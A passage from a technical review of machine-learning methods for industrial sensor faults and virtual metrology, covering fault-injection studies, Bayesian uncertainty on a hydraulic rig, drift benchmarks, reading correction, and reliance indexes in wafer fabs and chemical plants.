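Adding 1 °C to stored temperatures is a small example of a common type of experiment, in which researchers add a known fault to good data or a healthy machine and measure how the model's output changes. Because they know which sensor is wrong, by how much and since when, they can count missed faults and false alarms. A running plant seldom has this information, because nobody records when a gauge begins to drift. Researchers can also process the same wafers with and without the fault, so any difference in the model's error must come from the fault.

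An added fault is usually simpler than a real one. In software, a researcher can shift one column of data and leave the others as they were. In a running film chamber, the controller would also react to the faulty reading, and the stored data do not include the effects of that reaction. Real faults also have causes, such as heat or vibration, that can disturb several sensors at once. *A Lightweight Multi-Sensor Feature-Level Fusion Framework for Noise-Robust Fault Diagnosis*, a study of milling machines, describes its tests with Gaussian noise as a standardised comparison, not a full reproduction of industrial disturbance. The tests leave out, among other things, vibration from neighbouring equipment, electromagnetic interference, differences in how sensors are mounted and changes in spindle speed.

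If a technician fits a partly blocked filter to a machine, all the pressures and flows change together, as they would in a plant. But the researcher still chooses which faults to create and how severe to make them, and fitting a blocked filter does not reproduce the way a real one clogs over months.

### Sampled networks on a hydraulic rig

The operators of the rig in Yong and Brintrup's study, first published in 2019, can put its cooler, valve, pump and accumulator (a vessel that stores fluid under pressure) into degraded states without damaging them. The dataset contains 2,205 cycles of 60 seconds, recorded by 17 sensors. Yong and Brintrup calculated 272 features per cycle and trained a separate Bayesian network for each of five tasks. Four tasks were to predict the condition of a component, and the fifth was to predict whether the rig was running stably. Yong and Brintrup counted a prediction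 as certain if at least 40 of the network's 50 samples agreed.

| Task | F1-score | Correct when certain | Correct when uncertain | Estimated share uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler | 0.99 | 99.70% | 63.57% | 2% |
| Valve | 0.84 | 95.46% | 64.69% | 37% |
| Pump leakage | 0.90 | 96.56% | 66.91% | 22% |
| Accumulator | 0.76 | 95.84% | 61.26% | 57% |
| Stability | 0.92 | 96.84% | 59.92% | 13% |

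Yong and Brintrup do not report how many predictions were uncertain. The last column is a rough estimate that treats the F1-score as the overall share of correct predictions. For the valve, the figures are 95.46% for certain predictions, 64.69% for uncertain ones and 84% overall, so about (95.46 − 84)/(95.46 − 64.69), or 37%, of the predictions were uncertain. An F1-score is not an accuracy, so the true shares could differ by several points.

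The share of predictions labelled uncertain matters because someone has to check them. In 1,000 cycles, a technician who checked every uncertain prediction about the cooler would look at about 19 and find seven errors. For the accumulator, the technician would check about 570 predictions, find about 220 errors and miss about 18 more among the predictions labelled certain. The gap in error rate between certain and uncertain predictions is about as wide for the accumulator as for the cooler, but the warning is much less useful when it applies to more than half of all cycles.

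The study also did not test a new fault or a drifting sensor. The test cycles came from the same rig and included the same kinds of degraded states as the training cycles. Yong and Brintrup suggest that a factory could use uncertainty to detect corrupted sensors and decide when to retrain a model, but they leave experiments on sensor failure for later work.

Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification*, later used the same rig to measure the trade-off between accuracy and the number of uncertain predictions that a plant rejects. They used a different type of model, an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on healthy cycles reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly, so a large reconstruction error suggests a fault. The score was the geometric mean of the share of faulty cycles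 and the share of healthy cycles that the model classified correctly. They calculated it repeatedly while rejecting more and more of the uncertain predictions, then averaged the results, giving more weight to low rejection rates. On the rig, this average was 96.7% for an ensemble, compared with 93.5% without rejection.

Across the rig, a forging line and a set of standard benchmarks, the score for most tasks exceeded 90% after the researchers rejected 40% of the predictions, which is a large share to hand to a technician. Rejecting uncertain predictions brought no improvement for the accumulator when the uncertainty came from Monte Carlo dropout. The result also depended on how the software converted reconstruction errors into probabilities. Rejection improved the score in 41.5% of the runs on the rig with one conversion, and in 94.5% with a rescaled version of it. Yong and Brintrup mostly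 report the conversion that gave each model its best score, so the gains on a new machine would probably be smaller.

### Telling a faulty sensor from a failing cooler

An unusual reading can come from a change in the machine or a fault in the sensor, and the two need different repairs. Yong, Fathy and Brintrup (2021), in *Bayesian Autoencoders for Drift Detection in Industrial Environments*, tested whether uncertainty could help to tell them apart. They call a change in the machine "real drift" and a sensor fault "virtual drift". More commonly, virtual drift means a shift in the inputs and real drift means a change in the relation between inputs and output. A worn cooler that only makes the oil hotter would therefore be real drift in their terms and virtual drift in the usual ones.

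Ten autoencoders were trained on 70% of the cycles in which the rig's cooler was healthy. Each compressed 1,020 readings (17 sensors at 60 time points) into three numbers, reconstructed the readings from them, and estimated the noise in each reading. The estimated noise served as the aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the ten reconstructions as the epistemic uncertainty.

For the sensor faults, the researchers copied the remaining healthy cycles and changed one sensor at a time, adding either random noise of 5 to 25% or an offset of 5 to 25% of the sensor's mean. They call the offset a drift, but it was constant, so the experiment did not include the gradual onset that makes drift hard to notice. For the machine fault, they used cycles recorded with the cooler at 20% and 3% of its full efficiency.

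The reconstruction error rose in all of these cases, so an operator who saw only that number could not tell a noisy pressure sensor from a cooler close to failure. The researchers expected the learned noise estimate to rise with the sensor's noise, but it did not. This is probably because the network learned to estimate noise from healthy cycles, where each sensor's noise was always about the same, so it had no examples of noisier sensors. The estimate did rise sharply when the cooler was badly degraded, which affects many sensors at once.

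The measures were more informative in combination. In one pressure signal, a nearly failed cooler barely changed the reconstruction error but greatly increased both uncertainties. Added noise or an offset produced a large error but little change in the uncertainties. When Yong and colleagues plotted all three measures, the healthy, worn-cooler, noisy-sensor and offset-sensor cycles formed separate clusters. They judged the separation by eye and did not build a classifier, so the error rate of such a method is unknown. They also changed only one sensor at a time, while the cooler affected many. A faulty power supply that disturbed ten sensors might therefore look like a failing cooler.

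### Noise that does and does not matter

Real sensor noise does not always follow a bell curve. *Assessing the Influence of Sensor-Induced Noise on Machine-Learning-Based Changeover Detection* (*Sensors*, 2024) compares ten types of noise on a computer-controlled milling machine. The model used was LightGBM, which builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It was used to detect changeovers, the periods in which workers prepare the machine for a different product. Its inputs included the spindle speed, the feed rate, the current tool number, whether the door was open and signals from an indoor positioning system.

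The researchers raised the intensity of each type of noise from 0 to 95%. With Gaussian noise, accuracy stayed at about 98% up to an intensity of 20% and then fell steadily. No other type had such a clear limit. At an intensity of 80%, accuracy was 77.5% with coloured noise, in which successive errors resemble each other, and 98.9% with uniform noise, in which every error within a range is equally likely. With sudden spikes and dropouts, accuracy stayed at about 99% even at an intensity of 95%. Decision trees probably help because they only check whether a reading is above or below a threshold, so a huge spike does no more damage than a small one that crosses the same threshold.

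The 20% limit applies to sensors that were noisy from the start. The researchers added noise to both the training and test data, so the model could learn to allow for it. If a sensor became noisy only after deployment, a model trained on cleaner readings could lose accuracy at a lower noise level. The researchers also advise engineers to find out how much noise their sensors have before relying on the limit.

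The findings on flicker noise, a slow random fluctuation in electronic components, are inconsistent. In one comparison it was among the least harmful types of noise, and the researchers suggest adding it to training data to make models more robust. When they varied the intensity, it was among the four most harmful. They also tested "1/f noise" as a separate type, although engineers generally use both names for the same thing. Accuracy with 1/f noise fell to 85% at an intensity of 80%. The results for both therefore depend on how the software generated the noise, and recordings from real sensors would be a better guide.

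### Finding when a drift began

Many production steps yield a curve for each part, such as the force of a press plotted against its travel. As a tool wears, the curves change slightly from one part to the next. Engineers who want to trace the damaged parts need to know when the change began and ended. Few public datasets contain this information, partly because companies are afraid of revealing too much to competitors. Wolf and Windisch (2024), in *A Method to Benchmark High-Dimensional Process Drift Detection*, therefore generate artificial curves. They specify a few points on each curve, such as the position and height of its peak, and use an optimiser to fit a smooth curve to them. To create a drift, they move one of the points a little further with every part.

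Wolf and Windisch also propose a score that takes the order of the parts into account, the temporal area under the curve. Suppose the tool wears while the press makes parts 1,001 to 1,100, and a detector flags parts 1,041 to 1,140. The two ranges share 60 parts and together span 140, so the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. To compute the score, they average this overlap over all the drifts, plot it against the share of normal parts that the detector flags, for every possible alarm threshold, and take the area under the curve. The standard area under the curve replaces the overlap with the share of drifting parts that the detector flags, regardless of their order.

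They tested several detectors on five random versions of each of three datasets, which contained one, two and three drifts. On the dataset with one drift, random guessing achieved the best standard score. On the new score it was among the worst on every dataset, which supports the case for the new score. Detectors that first compressed the curves with an autoencoder were among the best on both scores, but the detectors got worse at finding drifts as the number of drifts increased. No detector recovered the three drifts in the largest dataset, where only about 30 of 30,000 curves belonged to a drift. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the normal curves in that dataset would produce about 300 false alarms.

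The benchmark rewards detectors for finding the period of change. After a drift ends, the point stays at its new position, but the later curves count as normal. A detector that keeps flagging parts made with the worn tool would therefore score lower, although a quality engineer might want those parts flagged. The drifts also follow a straight line, whereas real tools may wear quickly at first and then slowly, or chip.

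### Fewer false alarms, more missed faults

Uncertainty can also help to decide whether an unusual reading deserves an alarm. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, tested this on three systems. The first was a simulation of two connected water tanks. The second was the unit that injects urea into a heavy truck's exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Technicians had fitted it with partly blocked components. The third was a petrol engine's air path on a test bench, with a real leak in the intake and sensor faults that multiplied a reading by a constant.

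An ensemble of networks, trained only on fault-free data, predicts a sensor's reading from other signals. The system raises an alarm if the residual, the measured reading minus the predicted one, exceeds 2.576 times the predicted standard deviation. This threshold would give 1% false alarms if the errors followed a normal distribution, and it rises where the process is usually noisy. Multaheb, Zimmering and Niggemann (2021) argue for the same principle in *Expressing uncertainty in neural networks for production systems*, since a large gap between prediction and reading can be normal in an operating mode that varies a lot.

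If the networks' predictions differ too much, the system reports that conditions are outside the range of its training data and does not use the residual for diagnosis. It narrows down the cause by combining several residuals, each sensitive to different faults. A false alarm is especially harmful here because it rules out the correct explanation.

The table compares a fixed threshold, the adaptive threshold, and the adaptive threshold with the range check. A false alarm means the system ruled out "no fault" on healthy data, and a missed fault means it did not rule out "no fault" during a fault. All figures are percentages of time steps.

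| System | False alarms: fixed | False alarms: adaptive | False alarms: adaptive and range check | Missed: fixed | Missed: adaptive | Missed: adaptive and range check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 14.2 | 15.1 | 16.8 |
| Truck exhaust | 15.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 36.5 | 47.9 | 50.9 |
| Engine | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 34.6 | 35.9 | 38.4 |

The adaptive threshold produced almost all of the reduction in false alarms. On the truck, it also raised the share of missed time steps from 36.5% to 47.9%. A system that misses half the time steps during a fault can still detect the fault within seconds, as long as the misses are not all in one long stretch, so this increase is less serious than it looks.

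The range check mainly affected which residuals responded to a fault. In the water tanks, it reduced false alarms from 9.1% to 2.2% in residuals that should not have responded, but raised missed alarms from 23.0% to 43.8% in those that should have. A real fault also pushes readings outside the range of the training data, so the check can discard evidence of the fault. On all three systems, a combined measure of errors in finding and identifying faults was still lowest when both features were used. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that this result depends on the data, since their tests contained more harmless changes in operating conditions than suppressed faults.

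They also replaced the ensemble's range check with a support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the training inputs. On the combined measure, the support vector machine did better than the ensemble on the tanks and the truck but worse on the engine. The ensemble can miss a large change in an input that had little influence on the predictions during training, because the networks may still agree. The support vector machine checks every input, but it becomes less reliable as the number of inputs grows, because the training points are then spread too thinly to draw a good boundary.

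In the water tanks, a blocked outlet kept triggering a residual that should have been insensitive to it. This failure was unrelated to the uncertainty estimates. The network had learned a correlation between signals that held in the healthy system but was not the physical relation between them. The blockage broke the correlation, so the network's prediction was wrong.

### Correcting a reading before the model uses it

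Detecting a faulty sensor still leaves the plant without a good reading. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) proposes a method called MCC, which estimates what each sensor should read and partly corrects readings that look wrong. The soft sensor then uses the corrected readings.

The estimate for each sensor comes only from other sensors, so that a faulty reading is not used to check itself. Choosing those sensors by correlation alone is risky. For example, if the film plant's software calculates gas density from the pressure gauge, the two values are almost perfectly correlated, and when the gauge reads too high, the calculated density seems to confirm the error. Before training, a large language model therefore reads the plant's documentation and writes a description of each variable, including how the plant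 measures it and whether it is calculated from another one. Software converts these descriptions into vectors, which determine which sensors can serve as references for which others. A reference combines up to six readings from the present and the two previous time steps. The language model is not used once the system is running.

Suppose the gauge in the film chamber reads 11 Pa, while the reference calculated from gas flow and pump speed is 10 Pa. The typical gap between the two on healthy data is 0.125 Pa, so the conflict is 1/0.125 = 8. MCC reduces this number if the other sensors provide only weak support. With a weight of 0.4, the conflict is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2.

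A real process change can make many sensors disagree with their references at the same time. MCC therefore subtracts the median conflict of all the other sensors from each sensor's own conflict. If this gauge has a conflict of 3.2 and the median is 0.3, 2.9 remains, which points to a fault in the gauge. If a new recipe has raised the median to 3.0, only 0.2 remains, and MCC does not treat the gauge as faulty.

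The remaining conflict is then compared with those in healthy data. Below the 95th percentile, nothing happens. From there, the strength of the correction rises evenly from zero to one. Even at full strength, the reading does not move all the way to the reference. How far it moves depends on how reliable the reference was on healthy data:

corrected reading = reading + strength × reliability × (reference − reading)

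The reliability is 1/(1 + s), where s is the typical gap divided by the sensor's normal standard deviation. If the pressure has a normal standard deviation of 0.5 Pa, s is 0.25 and the reliability is 0.8. A conflict larger than any in the healthy data then gives a corrected reading of 11 − 0.8 = 10.2 Pa, and the predicted thickness falls from 105 to 101 nm, while the true value is 100 nm. A conflict at the 98th percentile of the healthy data gives a correction strength of 0.6 and a corrected reading of 10.52 Pa.

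Zong and his co-authors tested MCC with eight types of prediction model on three tasks: forecasting the temperature of a steel ladle during preheating, estimating the concentration of the slurry leaving a thickener (a tank that removes water from mining waste), and estimating the penicillin concentration in a simulated fermenter. MCC reduced the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors) by 30.7% on the unaltered test data, and by 80.3% when the researchers added faults such as offsets, drifts, spikes and missing values. The table shows the average reduction for each task.

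| Task | No added faults | Added faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ladle temperature | 39% | 90% |
| Thickener concentration | 9% | 86% |
| Penicillin concentration (simulated) | 44% | 65% |

Zong and colleagues call the unaltered data the "real test", but the penicillin data come from a simulator. The average reduction is about 24% for the other two tasks.

In the thickener experiments, the measured benefit of MCC depended heavily on the choice of test. The researchers added faults only to a test scenario that resembled the training data, while the unaltered test also included 12 less familiar scenarios, with changes such as sensor bias, delayed signals and different slurry. For one of the models, a Transformer, the average error without MCC was 0.0100 with the added faults and 0.0159 on the unaltered test, so the unfamiliar scenarios were harder than the added faults. MCC reduced the error with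 added faults by 78%, but the error on the unaltered test by only 9%. On the unaltered test, the eight models explained only about 20% of the variation in concentration, with or without MCC.

The researchers removed or changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table gives the Transformer's mean absolute error for penicillin.

| Version | No added faults | Added faults |
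|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.57 | 2.94 |
| Complete MCC | 1.18 | 0.66 |
| Descriptions assigned to the wrong sensors | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| References chosen by correlation | 1.76 | 1.27 |
| No subtraction of the median | 1.52 | 1.18 |
| Suspect reading replaced entirely | 2.12 | 1.99 |

Even with the descriptions mixed up, MCC removed almost half of the error, so much of the benefit comes from comparing each sensor with others. Correct descriptions account for the rest, as long as the documents match the equipment. Zong and colleagues recommend checking the documents against field records if they may be out of date. Replacing a suspect reading entirely with the reference was much worse than partly correcting it, because the reference also has errors.

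MCC passes on the corrected reading as a single number, with no indication that it is partly an estimate. The soft sensor's stated uncertainty therefore does not automatically widen when a correction is large. The researchers trained each prediction model on corrected readings, so their results do not show how well MCC would work when feeding an existing model that a plant cannot retrain.

Subtracting the median assumes that a process change affects many sensors and a sensor fault affects few. When the researchers shifted all 22 correctable readings in the fermenter together, MCC did not correct the volume reading. That is right if the process has changed, but wrong if a shared fault has shifted all the sensors. MCC can also wrongly correct an accurate reading. If a leaking seal in the film chamber raised the actual pressure to 11 Pa while the other sensors hardly changed, MCC would treat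 the gauge as faulty and lower its reading to 10.2 Pa. The model would then predict a thickness of 101 nm for a film that is 105 nm thick.

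## Records from wafer fabs and chemical plants

In a running plant, gauges age over months, technicians clean chambers and replace parts, and laboratory values arrive hours late. Controllers also react to faulty readings, so production records include effects that were missing from the experiments with added faults. But the cause of an error is seldom clear from these records. If the film model's error jumps by 5 nm after a maintenance visit, the cause could be a disturbed gauge, a cleaner chamber wall or a new part. There is no comparison group, because nobody ran the same chamber over the same weeks without the visit.

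### Checking one model against another

A plant that measures one wafer in 25 has no laboratory values for checking predictions on the other 24. In May 2006, National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan applied for a patent on a substitute check, the reliance index. *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system* (Cheng, Chen and Su, 2009) describes fitting two models of different types, for example a neural network and a linear regression, to data from the same past wafers. In that case, the neural network makes the prediction and the regression provides a reference value.

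The software expresses both predictions in standard deviations of the plant's past measurements and places a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around each. The reliance index is the area that the two curves share. If the predictions are d standard deviations apart, then

reliance index = 2 × Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Identical predictions give an index of 1, a gap of one standard deviation gives 0.62, and a gap of two gives 0.32.

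Suppose that past films averaged 100 nm with a standard deviation of 4 nm. If the neural network predicts 103 nm and the regression 99 nm, the index is 0.62. The plant chooses the largest error it can tolerate, say 3%, or 3 nm. The threshold is the index for two predictions 3 nm apart, which is 0.71, so this prediction fails. The bell curves don't affect whether a prediction passes, because the test only checks whether the two predictions are within 3 nm of each other.

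The curves always have the same width, so the index does not reflect how uncertain each model is. It also depends on the plant's history, so the same 4 nm gap would give an index of 0.80 in a plant whose films vary by 8 nm. The patent's example has a limit of 3% and a threshold of 0.567, which imply that the past measurements had a standard deviation of about 2.6% of their average. If those measurements followed a bell curve, always predicting the average would have met the 3% limit for about three wafers in four.

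### Similarity to the training data

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the laboratory value with a second prediction introduces errors into the reliance index. They therefore add the global similarity index, the scaled Mahalanobis distance between a wafer's readings and the average of the training wafers. Despite the name, a high value means the wafer is unlike the training data. In the later patents, the index is the squared distance divided by the number of inputs, so training wafers average about 1. Each input also has an individual similarity index, the number of standard deviations between its reading and its training average. When the global index is high, a technician ranks the individual indices to find the input that deviates most.

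The ranking does not help if only the combination of readings is unusual. In the chamber where temperature and pressure normally rise together, a wafer with temperature two standard deviations high and pressure two standard deviations low had a squared distance of 80. Its global index is 40, but its individual indexes are 2 and −2, which would not attract attention.

With many inputs, a single faulty sensor can have little effect on the global index. Cheng, Chen and Su set the threshold at two to three times the highest value among the training wafers. In their example with 24 inputs, the highest value was about 5 and the threshold was 15. If the inputs were uncorrelated, a single sensor's reading would have to be about 18 standard deviations from its average to exceed that threshold. *System and method for automatic virtual metrology* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2012) later used a stricter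 rule. It calculates each training wafer's distance from all the others, averages these distances after dropping the extremes, and multiplies the result by three. In one example the threshold was 3.48, which a single sensor among 24 would exceed at about 8 standard deviations.

The plant then combines reliance and similarity and shows the result as a coloured light.

| Light | The two models | The readings | Response |
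|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Agree | Familiar | Accept the prediction |
| Blue | Agree | Unfamiliar | Keep the prediction, but check the inputs that deviate most |
| Yellow | Disagree | Familiar | Investigate, since the reference model may be the one that is wrong |
| Red | Disagree | Unfamiliar | Do not rely on the prediction, and find the input that deviates most |

In the 2009 example, the software applied this rule to 24 wafers from one cassette and gave 21 green lights, one blue and two red. For one of the red wafers, the thirteenth input deviated most. Nobody measured these 24 wafers, so the example does not show whether the predictions with red lights were less accurate than the others.

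### When both models are wrong

Two models trained on the same wafers and given the same readings can make the same mistake. Suppose pressure in the film chamber normally varies by 0.5 Pa and the gauge starts to read 1 Pa too high. Both the neural network and the regression then predict 105 nm for a film that is 100 nm thick. Their predictions agree, so the reliance index is 1. The gauge's individual index and the global index are both 2, below the thresholds in both patent examples, so the light is green despite the 5 nm error.

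Residue on the chamber walls would have a similar result, because both models learned the relation that held before it built up. The reliance index can detect only errors that differ between the two models, such as those from a poor fit in a rarely used part of the operating range. It can also raise false alarms if the film's response to temperature is curved, because the network may be right where the straight-line regression is wrong, and the light then turns yellow for a good prediction.

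### Data quality and late laboratory values

A plant that updates its models automatically also has to keep bad data out of them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues use two data-quality indexes for this. The index for sensor readings combines correlated inputs into fewer components and measures how far a wafer's readings are from the average in those components. If the distance is more than about three times the usual value, the software issues a warning. It still makes a prediction for the wafer but does not use the wafer to update the models.

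The index for laboratory values compares each new value with those of past wafers that had nearly the same readings. The tolerance is the widest range of values in any group of wafers with similar readings. If the tolerance is 6 nm and similar wafers averaged 100 nm, the software in effect rejects laboratory values below 94 nm or above 106 nm and skips the update.

This rule catches typing errors and mix-ups between wafers, but it also rejects correct measurements after a large, sudden change in the process. If a new part makes every film 7 nm thicker, the software rejects the correct value of 107 nm and the model keeps its outdated relation. In *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, Kano and Ogawa describe the same difficulty in chemical plants. A gap between a soft sensor and an analyser does not show which is wrong. Engineers usually blame the soft sensor,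 although a blocked sampling line can make an analyser inaccurate.

Laboratory values also arrive late, after about six hours in an example from *Dual-phase virtual metrology method* (Cheng, Huang and Kao, 2009). The method therefore calculates every prediction twice. The software makes the first prediction as soon as a wafer's sensor data are complete, and a controller can use it to adjust the recipe for the next wafer on the same machine. When the laboratory value for one wafer in the cassette arrives, the software updates the models and recalculates the predictions for every wafer in that cassette. The controller of the next production step can use the recalculated values to compensate for a film that is too thick or too thin. The updated models also make the first predictions for later wafers.

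The software usually updates the models by tuning their existing parameters to the new wafer, which takes seconds. If the machine has been idle for a set time or an engineer requests it, the software instead rebuilds the models from the stored data, which takes minutes. In both cases, data from the newest wafer replaces data from the oldest.

A single laboratory value is a noisy basis for correcting predictions. If the pressure gauge reads 1 Pa too high, shifting all predictions by the full gap between the laboratory value and the prediction will remove most of the 5 nm error. If nothing has changed, the gap is only the ordinary scatter of 2 nm, and a full shift adds it to every later prediction, raising the typical error from 2.0 to 2.8 nm. A smaller shift adds less noise but takes longer to correct a real fault.

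The automatic system can also move a model from one machine to another. In a 2012 example, engineers built models on 60 wafers from one chamber of a six-chamber deposition machine and copied them to another chamber. The two chambers were nominally the same, but at first the errors were too large and the similarity index was extremely high. The software kept retraining until three measured wafers in a row met the limits for both models' errors and for the similarity index. The errors were within their limits after one retraining, but the third to fifth wafers were the first three in a row to meet all the limits. If the plant measures one wafer in 25, this takes about 125 wafers.

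### Weighting predictions in a controller

To adjust the recipe between wafers, a run-to-run controller keeps a running estimate of the offset, which is how far the process is from the result that the recipe should give:

new offset = w × (thickness − expected thickness) + (1 − w) × old offset

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and a larger weight makes the controller react faster. The controller should react less strongly to a predicted thickness than to a laboratory value. Cheng, Kao and Wu (2014), in *Advanced process control system and method utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index*, multiply w by the reliance index for the first 25 wafers after work on the machine, and by one minus the reliance index after that. If the reliance or similarity index fails its threshold, they set the weight to zero, so the offset does not change.

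Suppose w is 0.5, the old offset is zero, and a prediction with a reliance index of 0.8 is 4 nm above the expected thickness. If the wafer is among the first 25, the weight is 0.4 and the new offset is 1.6 nm. For a later wafer, the weight is 0.1 and the new offset is 0.4 nm.

Cheng and colleagues reason that a process needs strong corrections just after a modification, when it is unstable, and weak ones once it has settled. A small constant weight would also give weak corrections. Oddly, once the process has settled, their formula gives less reliable predictions more weight. A prediction on which the two models agree exactly gets a weight of zero, while one that barely passes the film plant's threshold of 0.71 gets about 0.15.

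The risk is different for the first 25 wafers. If a technician disturbs the pressure gauge during maintenance, both models predict 105 nm and the reliance index is 1. The controller gives this false value the same weight as a laboratory measurement and gradually reduces the real film thickness towards 95 nm. Without predictions, the film would have stayed at 100 nm. Kao, Cheng and colleagues (2013) warn in *Run-to-Run Control Utilizing Virtual Metrology With Reliance Index* that using an unreliable prediction may be worse than using none. They tested their controller in five simulated rounds of production, each following a change to the process or equipment. The simulations do not show how closely the reliance index follows real errors on a production line.

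### Six months in a plasma-etch chamber

Lynn, Ringwood and MacGearailt (2012), in *Global and Local Virtual Metrology Models for a Plasma Etch Process*, studied a production chamber that cuts trenches into wafers with plasma, an ionised gas. The chamber processed 18,513 wafers over six months and 18 maintenance cycles. The plant measured the etch rate, the speed at which the plasma removes material, for 793 of them, about one in 23.

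The researchers compared partial least squares (a linear method suited to correlated inputs), neural networks and Gaussian processes. They tried fitting a single model to all the training data, a separate model for each stage of the maintenance cycle, and a separate model for each group of similar cycles. They also tried a moving window, in which the software refits the model to the most recent measured wafers whenever a new laboratory value arrives. The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the etch rate, for models that use the machine's built-in sensors.

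| Approach | Partial least squares | Neural network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, tested on later wafers | 1.23 | 1.63 | 1.29 |
| Single model, test wafers interleaved with training wafers | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| One model per stage of the maintenance cycle | 1.43 | 2.01 | 1.57 |
| One model per group of similar cycles | 1.60 | 1.74 | 1.62 |
| Single model, same test wafers as the row above | 1.79 | 2.08 | 1.77 |
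| Moving window | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.14 |

The moving window had the lowest error for all three types of model, but the results do not all come from the same test wafers, so small differences between rows mean little. The models for groups of similar cycles look poor next to the first row, but they did better than a single model on the same wafers. That advantage disappeared with some other sets of inputs, and Lynn and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about grouping.

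The neural network's error was 1.26% when the test wafers were interleaved with the training wafers, but 1.63% when the test wafers came later. Interleaving also lowered the error of the Gaussian process, but not that of partial least squares. These results agree with the theory that randomly mixing training and test data understates the error of flexible models more than that of simple ones.

The best windowed model was a Gaussian process fitted to the last 70 measured wafers. Its predictions had a squared correlation of 0.75 with the measured rates of 493 test wafers, which were taken from a period when the chamber processed more than 11,000 wafers. Seventy measurements spanned about 1,600 processed wafers, while an average maintenance cycle lasted about 1,000. Just after maintenance, most of the measurements in the window were still from before it.

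Unlike the single models, the windowed models also had the most recently measured etch rate as an input, which immediately reflects a new level after maintenance. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of the window from the benefit of this input. It also omits the simplest alternative, predicting that the next wafer will have the same etch rate as the last measured one.

Even the best model missed the rapid fluctuations in etch rate. Lynn and colleagues suggest these came from earlier production steps or from differences in the incoming material, which the chamber's sensors did not record. The Gaussian process's 95% intervals were wide enough to contain most of these fluctuations, but the paper does not report the coverage. Adding an instrument that recorded 159 electrical properties of the plasma did not help much. The single model's error on later wafers fell from 1.23%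 to 1.21% with partial least squares and rose from 1.63% to 2.07% with the neural network.

One maintenance cycle produced readings unlike the others, and none of the models for the other groups could predict its etch rates accurately. The researchers recommend measuring more wafers when a chamber enters an unfamiliar state, so that engineers can fit a new model and check the product in the meantime. Fitting a Gaussian process took 26 seconds for 70 wafers and about five minutes for 250 on a computer of the time, while each laboratory result took several hours.

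### An ethylene plant over 300 days

Kano and Ogawa describe a soft sensor at Showa Denko's ethylene plant in Oita, Japan, that estimates the concentration of aromatic compounds, such as benzene and toluene, in the gasoline from a distillation column. The plant recorded the column's operating data every hour, but the laboratory usually measured the concentration only once a day. Without a good estimate between measurements, operators had to run the column well away from its limits, which made it less efficient.

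The soft sensor had nine inputs. Eight were measurements on the column, and the ninth was the outlet temperature of an upstream furnace, recorded four hours earlier because the material takes about that long to reach the column. Engineers started with about ten months of data and tested two methods on the next 300 days, from February to December 2007.

The first method was a recursive model, which uses each new laboratory value to adjust the existing parameters. It was updated every 24 hours. Around day 100, a compressor's pressure changed, after which the estimates differed consistently from the laboratory values. Over the whole period, the root mean squared error was 1.33 percentage points.

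The second method, correlation-based just-in-time modelling, builds a new local model from selected past data each time someone requests an estimate. An ordinary just-in-time method selects the past samples closest to the current readings. The correlation-based version also checks whether the readings were related to each other in the same way. Suppose that in one period the film chamber's pressure rose from 10 Pa at 400 °C by 0.5 Pa per degree, and in another by 0.3 Pa per degree. A new reading of 404 °C and 11.2 Pa fits the second period exactly, so the local model should use data from that period, even if the closest individual readings are from the first.

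This method reduced the error by about a third, to 0.90 percentage points, and raised the correlation between estimates and laboratory values from 0.67 to 0.83.

Kano and Ogawa conclude that recursive methods cannot cope with abrupt changes. They add that if a plant stays in a narrow operating range for a while, a recursive model adapts too closely to that range and then performs poorly outside it. The etch chamber also changed abruptly, at each maintenance event, yet the moving window worked well there. One difference is that a window discards old data completely, while a recursive model usually reduces their influence gradually. Kano and Ogawa do not report how quickly their recursive model discounted old data, and a faster setting might have shortened the biased period. They also do not compare the model with a simple correction that subtracts the average of recent errors, which could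 have removed a steady bias within a week or two.

If the database contains no period like the current one, local models have to wait for new laboratory values too, and this plant obtained only one value a day. The ethylene record is unusual because the likely cause of the error is known. But it covers only one such change at one plant, so it does not show how often local models would have the same advantage. Loss of accuracy after process changes was also the most common problem in a Japanese questionnaire about soft sensors.

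### A display factory in 2025

A more recent system at TCL China Star, a display panel maker in Shenzhen, covers many more products with far fewer measurements. Li, Ba and colleagues described it in 2025 in *TEG Electrical Virtual Measurement and Monitoring Based on Interpretable Machine Learning Method*. The factory measures the electrical properties of transistors on only about one glass sheet in 330. The system predicts two of these properties at 16 points on every sheet, usually more than two days before a measurement would be available. Its inputs are more than 2,000 process parameters from six production steps, and it combines a random forest (a set of decision trees) with a neural network.

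In a test on more than 80 sheets, the average error was 6.9% for the transistors' on-state current and 9.7% for their threshold voltage, the voltage at which they switch on. The R² values were 0.5 and 0.6, so the model's typical error was about 71% of the natural variation for the current and 63% for the voltage. The developers also report an accuracy of over 95%, but they count any current prediction within 15% and any voltage prediction within 0.6 V as correct.

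The factory sends the predictions to its statistical process control system, which raises an alarm when a value is outside its limits. Accurate alarms are difficult with an R² of 0.5 because predictions vary less than the real values. With a model fitted by ordinary least squares, a panel whose true value is three standard deviations from the average would be predicted, on average, to be only 1.5 away. To reduce this problem, the developers added artificial examples of out-of-range panels to the training data. They also added the neural network because the random forest's predictions lie too close to the average, and they credit the network with better predictions near the limits. They report six abnormal samples among about 10,000 sheets, but not how many abnormal sheets the system missed.

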